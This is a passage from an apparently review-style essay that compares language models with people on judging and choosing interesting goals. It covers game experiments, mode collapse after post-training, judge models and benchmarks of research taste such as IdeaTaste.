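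A second game tested how long players stick with a goal. The player fills a net with crab, octopus or fish, and loses the whole catch by switching to another animal. The amounts on offer change, so switching is sometimes the better choice, but people tend to hold on too long. Gemini and Qwen3 held on about as much as people did, GPT-5 held on longer, and Centaur gave up too early. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Matching people in this game partly means making the same mistake of holding on too long. The human data were public, so Gemini's training data may have included them.

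### Whether the game measures interest

The potion game may be a poor test of what human text teaches about interest, because there is little in it to find interesting and no one has written about which colours of potion are more interesting than others. The potions differ in difficulty, in how much the player has practised them, and in how they relate to one another, so the game mostly tests how a player divides practice among similar goals. A model could do this badly and still be excellent at choosing interesting mathematics problems. The nonsense words made little difference, which suggests that meaning had little to do with the models' choices.

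The question in the prompt also differs from the one in OMNI, where the model only advises on what an agent should learn next. In OMNI, the yellow potion that GPT-5 kept choosing would be on the list of mastered tasks, and the model would only have to recognise that making it again is repetitive. An assistant asked which potion it would like to create may have no reason to prefer an unknown one.

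The student persona comes closer to asking what a person would do, and it didn't help much. But the model still played its own game from the start, where one odd early choice changes everything that follows. A fairer test of the model as an adviser would show it a real student's first 50 turns and ask which goal that student chose next, or which goal would be most worth trying.

Models' choices can also depend on whether they can decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the values models state with the choices they make. The two agreed much better when models could decline to state a value but still had to make a choice. When they could decline both, the correlation fell to about zero or below. The potion game forces a choice on every turn, so some of the models' repetition may reflect indifference rather than a preference for one potion.

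GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, which may have hurt its performance. The test with 100 words of reasoning partly addresses this concern, as does a later test of GPT-5.4 at a medium reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 played the original game through a web browser with the same instructions as the students. It succeeded on 27% of free turns and 18% of test turns, and often repeated recipes that had failed. However, it had to read the screen and click, so some of its failures may have been unrelated to its choice of goals.

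All five models are now out of date, and newer ones may well learn the recipes easily, but that wouldn't necessarily make their choices more like people's. Gemini, the best learner of the five, scored further above the human average on the test than it would have if it had learned as people do.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found that somewhat newer models do have consistent preferences of their own. In the study, 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose between two tasks and then started the one they had picked. Given a short and a long version of the same task, they chose the short one more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

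That seems to conflict with GPT-5 making the same potion 144 times. The success message may have led it to continue, or a model may avoid tedium only when the prompt gives it an option to do so. Either way, a preference found in one setting is a poor guide to what a model will do in another.

Wang and colleagues also let the models choose what to do. The models wrote 400 essays on subjects of their choice, most often memory and attention, and another model labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative". Their choices differed more when they had a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Many people would enjoy these activities too, but the study had no human comparison, so it can't show how much the models' preferences differ from people's.

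### Tasks that people and GPT-4o invented

Choosing from a menu of six potions doesn't require thinking of goals, which is the hardest part of setting them. Another paper called *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the tasks that people and GPT-4o make up.

In one study, 176 people imagined being in a room with everyday objects and invented ways to pass the time. Some lists of objects included a person, and others included a mannequin. Each participant described at least three tasks, with a goal and a way of keeping score. GPT-4o did the same, once with only these instructions and once with each participant's values and thinking style added to the prompt.

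The results were quite different, even with the added profiles:

| Kind of task | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| For more than one player, when another person was present | 58% | 29% | 24% |

When GPT-4o was given the participants' profiles, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic. The participants suggested a more even mix, including pillow fights and guessing games. Participants who valued change over tradition tended to invent tasks that others rated as more novel and more fun, but GPT-4o did not show this pattern even with their profiles.

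Then 75 other people rated the tasks without knowing who or what had written them, and they rated GPT-4o's tasks as more novel and more fun than the human ones. GPT-4o got higher ratings while proposing things that people seldom propose, so this is a clear case in which the goals people rate as interesting differ from the goals they choose.

The advantage was small, though. Dividing each test statistic by the square root of the number of tasks gives an estimated effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, of about 0.21 for novelty and 0.10 for fun. The comparison may also have favoured GPT-4o, because the raters saw every task that people invented but only the first one GPT-4o wrote for each profile. This would have lowered the human average if people's third ideas were worse than their first. And the raters read only the descriptions, so a well-written description could have raised a task's score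 for fun.

Lu and colleagues attribute the differences to GPT-4o's lack of a body and of motives of its own. They suspect that training on human ratings increased the differences by rewarding engaging answers, since people seldom find a suggestion to lie down or tidy up engaging. They didn't test this, and GPT-4o was the only model in the study. The instructions may also have mattered. A person told to pass the time in a living room might reasonably suggest a rest, while an assistant probably responds as if asked for clever ideas.

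The human tasks aren't obviously the better target for a designer of an open-ended system. An agent that copied people's choices faithfully would spend about a third of its time on relaxation and housework, which people choose for reasons an agent doesn't share, such as being tired or having a messy room. A designer who wants the agent to learn new skills may prefer to use what people say is interesting rather than what they choose to do. Simulating human behaviour does require people's actual choices, and GPT-4o was clearly poor at reproducing them.

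## What pretraining contributes and what later training changes

Nearly every model that researchers have compared with people had already gone through post-training. Lu and colleagues, for example, suspected that training on human ratings had changed the tasks GPT-4o invented, but they had no earlier version of the model to test this on. To find out what pretraining contributes, researchers need to compare a model before and after post-training.

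### What each stage rewards

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues whatever text it is given. After the start of a bored review it predicts more boredom, and after the start of a fan letter it predicts enthusiasm. It has learned to imitate many people's sense of what is interesting, and there is no particular reason for it to favour any of them. An assistant has to answer in one voice, so post-training has to make the model favour one sense of what is interesting.

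Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. If the examples come from only a few sources, the model may pick up only a few tastes. In preference training, the next stage, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the kind they choose. Many answers to "Which of these tasks is interesting?" are defensible, but this training favours the ones that raters like on average.

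Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could distort a model's judgment of what is interesting in another way. A model learns nothing from problems it always solves, so developers need hard ones, and training on these might teach it to treat difficulty as a sign of worth. This would fit Mishra and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' ratings of interest follow difficulty very closely. But most of the other models showed a milder form of the same pattern, and the study didn't compare any model with an earlier version of itself. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) turned reasoning on and off in the same models while they rated the creativity of pictures, and found that reasoning did not meaningfully improve agreement with people. That experiment tested only the effect of reasoning before answering, so the training behind that reasoning might still have changed the ratings.

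### How a liking for the familiar narrows a model

After post-training, a model often gives the same few answers again and again. Researchers call this mode collapse, the mode being the most common answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the raters, who tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. For answers of equal merit, they show that ideal preference training gives

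$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{\gamma} \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here *π<sub>ref</sub>(y)* is the base model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *π\*(y)* is the probability after training. *α* measures how strongly raters favour typical text, and *β* measures how strongly training keeps the model close to its base version. If *α* is above zero, *γ* is above 1 and common answers become more common.

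Suppose a base model suggests four tasks to an agent in a kitchen, and raters consider them equally good. The table shows how often the model would suggest each one for three illustrative values of *γ*. The last row expresses the entropy of the suggestions as a number of tasks, as with the goals in the potion game.

| Suggested task | Base model (*γ* = 1) | *γ* = 3 | *γ* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil an egg | 40% | 64% | 87.6% |
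| Make toast | 30% | 27% | 11.7% |
| Sharpen a knife | 20% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Grow mould on a crust | 10% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Tasks in effective use | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

A model that nearly always suggests the same task because of mode collapse could still rank a list of tasks exactly as its base version would. Mode collapse is therefore a direct problem for a system like OMNI-EPIC, which needs a model to invent tasks, but it may do little harm to a filter that sorts a fixed list.

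It could also harm the filter if the tasks differ in merit. The base model's odds are 4 to 1 for the egg over the mould. At *γ* = 3 they become 64 to 1, so the mould would need a far larger advantage in merit to rank above the egg.

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, where both answers in a pair had the same prompt and the same correctness score. Raters tended to score an answer as more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability, with *α* estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Some of this apparent bias could be good judgment, because a clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful than an equally correct but less clear one.

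### Models before and after post-training

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also followed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 through Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. They measured how much its continuations of a poem differed in meaning from one another. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss came before the preference stage, so that stage's raters can't be the main cause. Raters' preferences may still have contributed indirectly, if the example answers used in fine-tuning came from models that had already been through preference training.

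The training examples seem to matter a good deal. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model, on 15 tasks. One version lost 62% of the base model's variety while learning to reason by imitating two other models. Another, whose examples came from more sources, lost 38% in fine-tuning and a further 23% in preference training. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average, so practice on checkable problems doesn't have to destroy variety.

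Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. For stories, which have no correct answers, the base model's 16 responses per prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the fully post-trained models' to about 2.6. But GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the fully post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all the variety, but their stories were preferred in only about half their comparisons.

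The same tradeoff appears in a test that asks for words that are as unrelated as possible. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gave the test to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words a model used across 40 answers from 296 to 97. GPT-5.4, which scored highest of 55 models, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Someone who saw only one answer would think the model inventive, but an open-ended system that asked thousands of times would keep getting many of the same words.

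*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers are more varied than the human or other data they should match, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked people directly how original poems were. They held four contests, on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, each with five poems from a Llama 3.1 base model and five from each of two post-trained versions. People compared the poems in pairs, with separate comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the poem judged most original in all four contests, which would happen by chance about once in 81 tries. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and wrote the most preferred one once. Across the poems, preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with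 originality.

If developers train on preferences like these, they have little reason to expect the resulting models to be original. But originality is only half of interestingness, and West and Potts didn't ask which poems were interesting. One winning base-model poem has rhymes about adenosine and synapses, and readers could easily find it original without wanting to read more.

Two of their other tests suggest where the narrowing starts. Asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, as people do. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so later training seems to have exaggerated a habit learned in pretraining. In rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern of this kind. GPT-5's repetition in the potion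 game looks a little similar, but only a test of its base model could show whether post-training caused it.

### Whether judgment narrows as well

These comparisons all concern what models write, but OMNI's filter depends on how they judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested writing and judging in the same models. It used two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Every version, from the base model onwards, wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

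Base models are bad at following instructions, so Nik Khah and Bahreini didn't have the judges write anything. Each prompt showed two stories and ended just before the answer, A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. They then swapped the order of the stories and averaged the results.

After later training, the models' writing was more predictable, by 7 to 9% in OLMo-2 and about 24% in Zephyr, as measured by each word's surprisal under the other family's base model. Their judging hardly changed, and when they were asked which story was better, the best estimate of the increase in preference for the more predictable story was under one percentage point for every trained judge. The data don't rule out an increase of up to about five points on pairs that differed widely in predictability.

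This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a post-trained model as a filter, but the evidence comes from two small model families and ten story prompts. Each pair also contained stories from two different training stages, so a preference for unpredictable writing would be hard to distinguish from a preference for stories by later models.

The word used in the question mattered more. As a check, the judges had to choose between a story and the same words in random order. When asked which was "more creative", the two base models chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time, but every post-trained version failed. Most usually answered A whichever text came first, and one Zephyr version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. All seven versions passed when asked which was "better".

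Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that the odd Zephyr version treated "creative" as "unusual". Nobody seems to have run this check on "interesting", the word in OMNI's prompts. A designer could run it in an afternoon and probably should, because a judge that treats "interesting" as "unusual" would bring back the noisy-television problem.

Pretraining also affects judgment in ways that later training doesn't remove. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score answers as human raters would and supply the feedback for some kinds of preference training. They had ten reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words like "love", and those built on Meta's Llama favoured words like "freedom". The pretrained models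 underneath differed in the same way, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data.

So a judge's taste can come partly from pretraining, as the premise requires. But the finding also raises a problem for the premise, because both companies trained on huge amounts of human text and their models ended up with different tastes. If the same is true of interest, there may be no single human notion of interestingness for a model to learn, and a designer's choice of base model would partly decide which tasks the agent practises.

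### One score, one taste

People who discuss AI writing online often argue that training a model towards a single quality score will give it a single aesthetic, however carefully developers choose the raters. Suppose half the readers score a strange story 9 and the other half score it 2, while everyone gives a pleasant story 6. The strange story averages 5.5 and loses, although half the readers much prefer it. Hiring professional editors as raters would change whose average the model learns, but the model would still learn an average, and training harder would only move it closer to that average.

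Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 people's judgments of each item for *Artificial Hivemind* and found some support for this. Reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality and people disagreed about them.

One reply is that a designer can name a particular reader. Pretraining text contains much writing by and about individual critics and scientists, so a model might predict what one of them would find interesting. Post-training seems to weaken this ability. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models a task description and a few examples, often one person's earlier answers, and had them predict the next answer. Instruction tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Naming a reader may therefore work best with a base model, but the open-ended systems described so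 far mostly use assistants.

Designers can also ask an assistant for several answers at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues told models to give five answers with a probability for each. This kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety in the poem test, while ordinary requests kept 24%. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers did about as well or better. Asking repeatedly for one answer works badly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly among options gave the same one in over 94% of calls.

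Another response is to pool models, which did recover the spread of people's ratings of mathematics problems. Pooling may help less with new ideas if the models all produce the same ones. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often gave similar answers. In one case, two models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

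In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that the similarity scores exaggerate this. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, but even answers to the same request with clearly different ideas typically score about 0.7. Counting ideas directly gives more convincing evidence. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers included a river.

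A river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models could be reproducing human habits faithfully. Neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

### The missing experiment

To isolate what pretraining contributes, researchers would need checkpoints of one model from many points during pretraining and after each later training stage. They would have each checkpoint choose the more interesting task from the same set of pairs, then compare its choices with people's ratings. The prompt would contain no examples, since those in OMNI's Crafter prompt revealed the OMNI researchers' own rule. Labeling the two tasks A and B and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each label would allow even early checkpoints to be tested. The board games that Collins and colleagues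 used might suit this experiment well, because people have already rated them for fun.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Nik Khah and Bahreini come closest, but they started from finished base models and had no human ratings of interest.

The model's agreement with people about which games are interesting could rise during pretraining just because the model was getting better at understanding the rules. The researchers should therefore also ask it which game is longer or harder, and check whether agreement about interest rises separately. If agreement jumps after fine-tuning, the model might have learned what people like during fine-tuning, or only how to answer questions about what it had learned before.

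Giving early and late checkpoints the same brief post-training would help to separate these explanations. If the late checkpoints then matched people much better than their improved grasp of the rules could explain, the difference would be due to pretraining. But this wouldn't show which part of the training text mattered. To test OMNI's explanation directly, researchers would have to remove remarks about what is interesting or boring from the text and pretrain the model again, which would be expensive for a model of any size.

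## Model and researcher choices of research directions compared

Research is a demanding test of whether models share people's sense of what is worth exploring. Researchers have more reason to choose carefully than game players do, because a wrong choice can waste a year rather than a turn. They are also experts working on open problems, so a model can't just repeat an answer it has read. Their papers record which problems they chose and how they approached them, but leave out most of the projects they dropped.

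### Comparing proposals with a year of papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this record to compare models with whole research communities. They studied four fields of AI research: systems for training and running models, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change), and automated research. They cut off the literature at the end of 2025, which left between 30,000 and 95,000 papers to search in each field. Six language models then wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same fields between January and August 2026.

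Some of the models received only a description of the field. Others also received a topic, a list of the field's most common tasks and methods, or both a topic and access to proposals from an earlier round.

The comparison covers what each document cites and what idea it proposes. For citations, the score is the number of references that a proposal and a paper share, divided by the number of different references in the two together:

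$$J = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

Two documents that cite 20 papers each and have six in common score 6/34, or about 18%. Each proposal's score is its highest overlap with any 2026 paper, and each 2026 paper's score is its highest overlap with any proposal. The final figure is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is high only when both are high. A model therefore can't do well by aiming all its proposals at one popular area.

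For ideas, a language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model took each 2026 paper, looked at the five most similar proposals, and decided for each heading whether any of them agreed with the paper. The score is the weighted share of headings on which the papers found a counterpart. Rare kinds of agreement have more weight:

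$$w = -\log_2 p$$

Here *p* is the share of 2026 papers that match at least one other 2026 paper under that heading. About 24% of papers match another on problem and 5% on approach, so a matching approach counts roughly twice as much as a matching problem.

Researchers seldom duplicate one another, so nobody should expect scores near 100%. Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other and called the average over the four fields the human level, which was 18.6% for citations and 12.3% for ideas. The models reached about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas. If every document cited 20 papers, a researcher would share about six references with the closest colleague, and a model would share about two with the closest researcher.

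The human level is slightly inflated because each 2026 paper could be matched with any of thousands of others, while a typical group of proposals held only 300. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers. The models' scores rose slowly and then levelled off well below the human level, so the smaller number of proposals alone doesn't explain the gap.

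Researchers also had newer information than the models, which could search only work from before 2026. An author writing in August could respond to a paper from March, and one laboratory may publish two papers on the same idea. Some of the gap therefore reflects what the researchers knew rather than their taste.

Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the papers. If so, it didn't help them, since they reached about 14% of the human level for ideas, while the two older models reached about 26%.

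### Problems and approaches

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are fairly good at finding the directions a community works on and much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. They report separate results for two models under four of the headings. The table shows the share of 2026 papers with a counterpart, averaged over the four fields and, for the models, over the four kinds of instruction.

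| Counterpart found among | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 6.4% | 12.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Both models matched problems far more often than approaches, but so did the researchers, because approaches are more specific and so harder to match. When the models' scores are compared with the human level, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash fits the conclusion well, reaching 8% of that level on problems and less than 1% on plans. Llama 4 Scout reached about a quarter to a third of the human level in every category, so it had no special difficulty with approaches.

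A proposal can sound sensible and still count as a miss. Some large models consist of many smaller networks called experts, and a computer that can't hold them all in fast memory wastes time fetching the ones it needs. A 2026 paper addressed this by retraining the part of the model that picks the experts, so that it would favour those it had used recently. One proposal by Qwen3.8-27B, which counts as a miss, left the model unchanged and suggested predicting which experts it would need and fetching them early. Another proposal by Qwen3.8-27B did suggest the retraining.

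Whether models find the right directions also depends on how much help they get. For automated research, Zhong and colleagues labelled every paper and every DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposal with its task and method. The papers covered 200 different tasks. An equal number of proposals covered 36 tasks when the model could choose freely, 125 when it received topics, and 192 when it could also read earlier proposals.

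The program drew those topics roughly in proportion to how common they were in the literature, so much of the variety came from the program. No one assigns topics to an open-ended system, so 36 is the most relevant of these figures. When given topics and earlier proposals, the model covered about twice as much of the community's work, measured by combinations of task and method, but it matched only slightly more ideas.

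### Whether a mismatch means poor taste

Zhong and colleagues say in an appendix that a score does not by itself show whether research is good or bad. But in the main text they conclude that low matching reflects "a deficit in research taste rather than a mere difference in preference".

That conclusion needs separate evidence, because what a community publishes depends partly on fashion, funding and which tools have just come out. The 2026 papers also include many preprints that no journal or conference had reviewed. A model with excellent judgment might ignore a popular topic that is about to stop producing new results. A model that matched the community perfectly would propose only what researchers were going to do anyway, so it would be of little use as a source of ideas.

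Separately, 11 experienced reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. Half the proposals had a counterpart among the papers. The table gives average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | 2026 papers | All proposals | Proposals with a counterpart | Proposals without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
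| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 46.6 |

The proposals trailed the papers by only 4 points on presentation but by 20 on expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper had the lowest expected success. If they were mostly good ideas that researchers had overlooked, the reviewers should have rated their chances higher. This supports the link between matching no human paper and being weak, though proposals with and without a match received nearly the same overall ratings.

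Expected success is also the score on which published papers have the biggest advantage. Researchers mostly publish approaches that worked, so reviewers never saw many of the bad ones, whereas nobody had tested the models' proposals. The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers labelled the proposals as AI-written in 86% of reviews, compared with 39% for the papers, and someone who suspects that a machine wrote a plan may doubt that it will work. An original idea could also look unpromising to reviewers who share their field's assumptions, as Stanley and Lehman's account of stepping stones would predict.

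A comparison between the six models suggests the opposite. The table shows how well each model matched researchers' ideas and the overall rating its proposals received. The match scores are averages across the four fields for models that had topics and access to earlier proposals.

| Model | Idea matching, as a share of the human level | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 22.5 |
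| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 13% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11% | 46.9 |

The rank correlation between how well models matched researchers and how highly they were rated is −0.94, with the best-matching model rated worst and the least-matching model rated best. Chance alone would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, about once in 60 tries. The ratings rest on only 16 proposals per model, so the exact order may not be reliable. But the table gives little support for using the matching score to decide which model has the best taste.

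Vagueness may explain part of the pattern. A broad proposal, such as making language models use less memory, shares its problem and motivation with dozens of papers, so it has more possible matches than a specific one. Llama 4 Scout's proposals scored only 14 for soundness and 30 for presentation, which would be consistent with vagueness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the 2026 papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success.

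Most of these models are small or cheap, and none is among the strongest now available. K2 Horizon is much larger than Qwen3.8-27B and did no better, but one such case is weak evidence about what the best models would propose.

### Choosing between two next steps

Writing a research proposal takes many skills besides taste. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested the choice of research direction on its own. They gave models the goal of a real machine-learning project and its results so far, then offered two possible next steps. One came from the future work the project's authors recommended, and the other from the future work in a similar paper.

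For example, one project had trained search agents to answer questions from biomedical papers. The options were to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as a way to follow citations from paper to paper, or to let human experts approve and correct the agents' decisions. The authors had recommended the tools.

The test has 80 such pairs, drawn from 19 papers from December 2025 to February 2026. Eight models chose from each pair in both orders. A model agreed with the authors if it chose their step both times, and stably disagreed if it chose the other step both times. Otherwise its answer depended on the order. A model that guessed at random would agree with the authors in 25% of pairs, stably disagree in 25%, and change its answer in 50%.

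| Model | Chose the authors' step both times | Chose the other step both times | Changed with the order | Authors' step, per single question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 64% |
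| Qwen3 Max (Thinking) | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |

In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' step in 58 of 95 answers, or 61%. This figure is not comparable with the table's first column, so it doesn't show that people did better than most of the models. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so one lucky guess counted as agreement, while a model had to choose the authors' step in both orders.

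The last column removes this difference by counting half of the pairs where a model's answer changes with the order, because the model picks the authors' step in one of the two orders. For Llama 4 Maverick, this gives 45% + 20%/2 = 55%. The eight models average 64%, close to the people's 61%.

Even these figures aren't fully comparable. The people answered questions about 23 selected pairs instead of all 80, and they could decline to choose, which they did 12% of the time. Few were established researchers, and six of the ten had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. The pilot shows that the authors' choices are hard to guess, but it doesn't measure how often experts would agree with them.

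A crude method, always choosing the step closer in meaning to the project description as measured by embeddings, would agree with the authors on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), more often than either the models or the people did. A high score on this test could therefore come from noticing which step belongs to the paper, without judging which is more worthwhile. The models seem not to have relied on closeness, since about 77% of their stable disagreements were on pairs where the authors' step was the closer one.

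The models often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models stably preferred the other step, and in three pairs all eight did. If the models' disagreements had been unrelated, all eight would almost never have disagreed with the authors on the same pair. The models may share a taste that differs from the authors', or the other step may have been better, since other researchers had proposed it for a similar project. In three of the pilot's 23 pairs, nobody who made a choice picked the authors' step.

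A model might also know which step a project's researchers would want and still prefer another. To test this, Trehan and Chopra returned to 157 of the stable disagreements and asked the models which step the project's own researchers would choose. The models repeated their original choice in 73% of cases and switched to the researchers' step in only 7%, so they were apparently wrong about what the researchers wanted in most cases. GPT-5.2 Pro switched in 5 of 24 cases, so it did sometimes seem to know what the researchers wanted and disagree.

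Recommendations for future work are weaker evidence of taste than the papers in IdeaTaste. Authors can recommend a step they never intend to take, so their recommendations are closer to ratings than to choices. Trehan and Chopra accept that the recommended step may not be the best one, so they report agreement instead of accuracy.

### A narrower range of ideas

A model's ideas can each be reasonable but monotonous as a collection. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this by sorting ideas into kinds. They started from 11,683 papers published at three leading machine-learning conferences or in *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that its idea probably grew out of. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models, asked each for a new idea, and compared the results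 with the idea in the published paper.

Their taxonomy sorts each idea by the reason for doing the study and by its method, with seven kinds of each. The reasons are a contradiction, a missing explanation, a mismatch in scope, a gap in the evidence, disconnected bodies of work, a risk of failure, and a resource bottleneck. The methods are synthesising existing ideas, extending scope, improving robustness, deriving a formal result, mapping a phenomenon empirically, building an artefact, and optimising. GPT-5.4-mini assigned the labels, and two of the researchers mostly agreed with it on a sample of 150 papers.

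The last two rows of the table show variety as the effective number of kinds used, calculated the same way as for the goals in the potion game, so the maximum is 7.

| | Human ideas | Ideas from the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Reason is to connect separate bodies of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method is mainly synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Kinds of reason in effective use | 6.1 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
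| Kinds of method in effective use | 6.0 | 4.1 to 5.5 |

After reading a few related papers, the models usually proposed combining them. In a closer analysis of two models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of one-sentence summaries of their ideas, but in 2% of summaries of the researchers' ideas. Researchers more often replaced one part of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had treated together.

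Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas did well individually but had a narrow range. GPT-5.4-mini scored them as slightly more specific than the human ideas and less full of stock phrases. But about 35% of Claude's ideas would need a different kind of reason for its overall mix of reasons to match the human mix.

The set-up may have encouraged this preference, since anyone given half a dozen papers and told to find gaps across them will naturally think of combining them. Chen and colleagues found the same preference when they reworded the instructions, but they still supplied the half-dozen papers. The models also had no failed experiment or odd result in mind, as a researcher usually does when coming to a paper.

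The human ideas had also been through far more selection. Researchers had worked on them for months and reviewers had accepted the papers, while the models' ideas were first drafts. A researcher's first idea after reading six papers might well be to combine two of them, and a fairer comparison would use ideas that people wrote down at that stage.

Even so, the models largely failed to move away from the pattern. Giving the two models tested summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts made their mix of ideas slightly less like the human one. Reasoning before answering made the mismatch worse, raising the share of ideas about connecting separate work from 50% to 71% in Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

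Different models also tend to produce similar ideas. Ideas that two models generated from the same papers had an average similarity of 0.83, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 between each model's ideas and the researchers'. Pooling ideas from several models may therefore add little variety here too.

Combining ideas may still be a good way to do research. Chen and colleagues measured how often each kind of idea appears, and a field might benefit from more synthesis than its researchers produce. But in an open-ended system, a judge with a strong bias towards connecting ideas would keep selecting one kind of task, however good the first few were.

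### What the strongest models do

These comparisons mostly used models that are now well behind the best. The research group Epoch AI has tested stronger models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, writing short research articles and designing graphics. Its researchers grade the results as they would a colleague's work.

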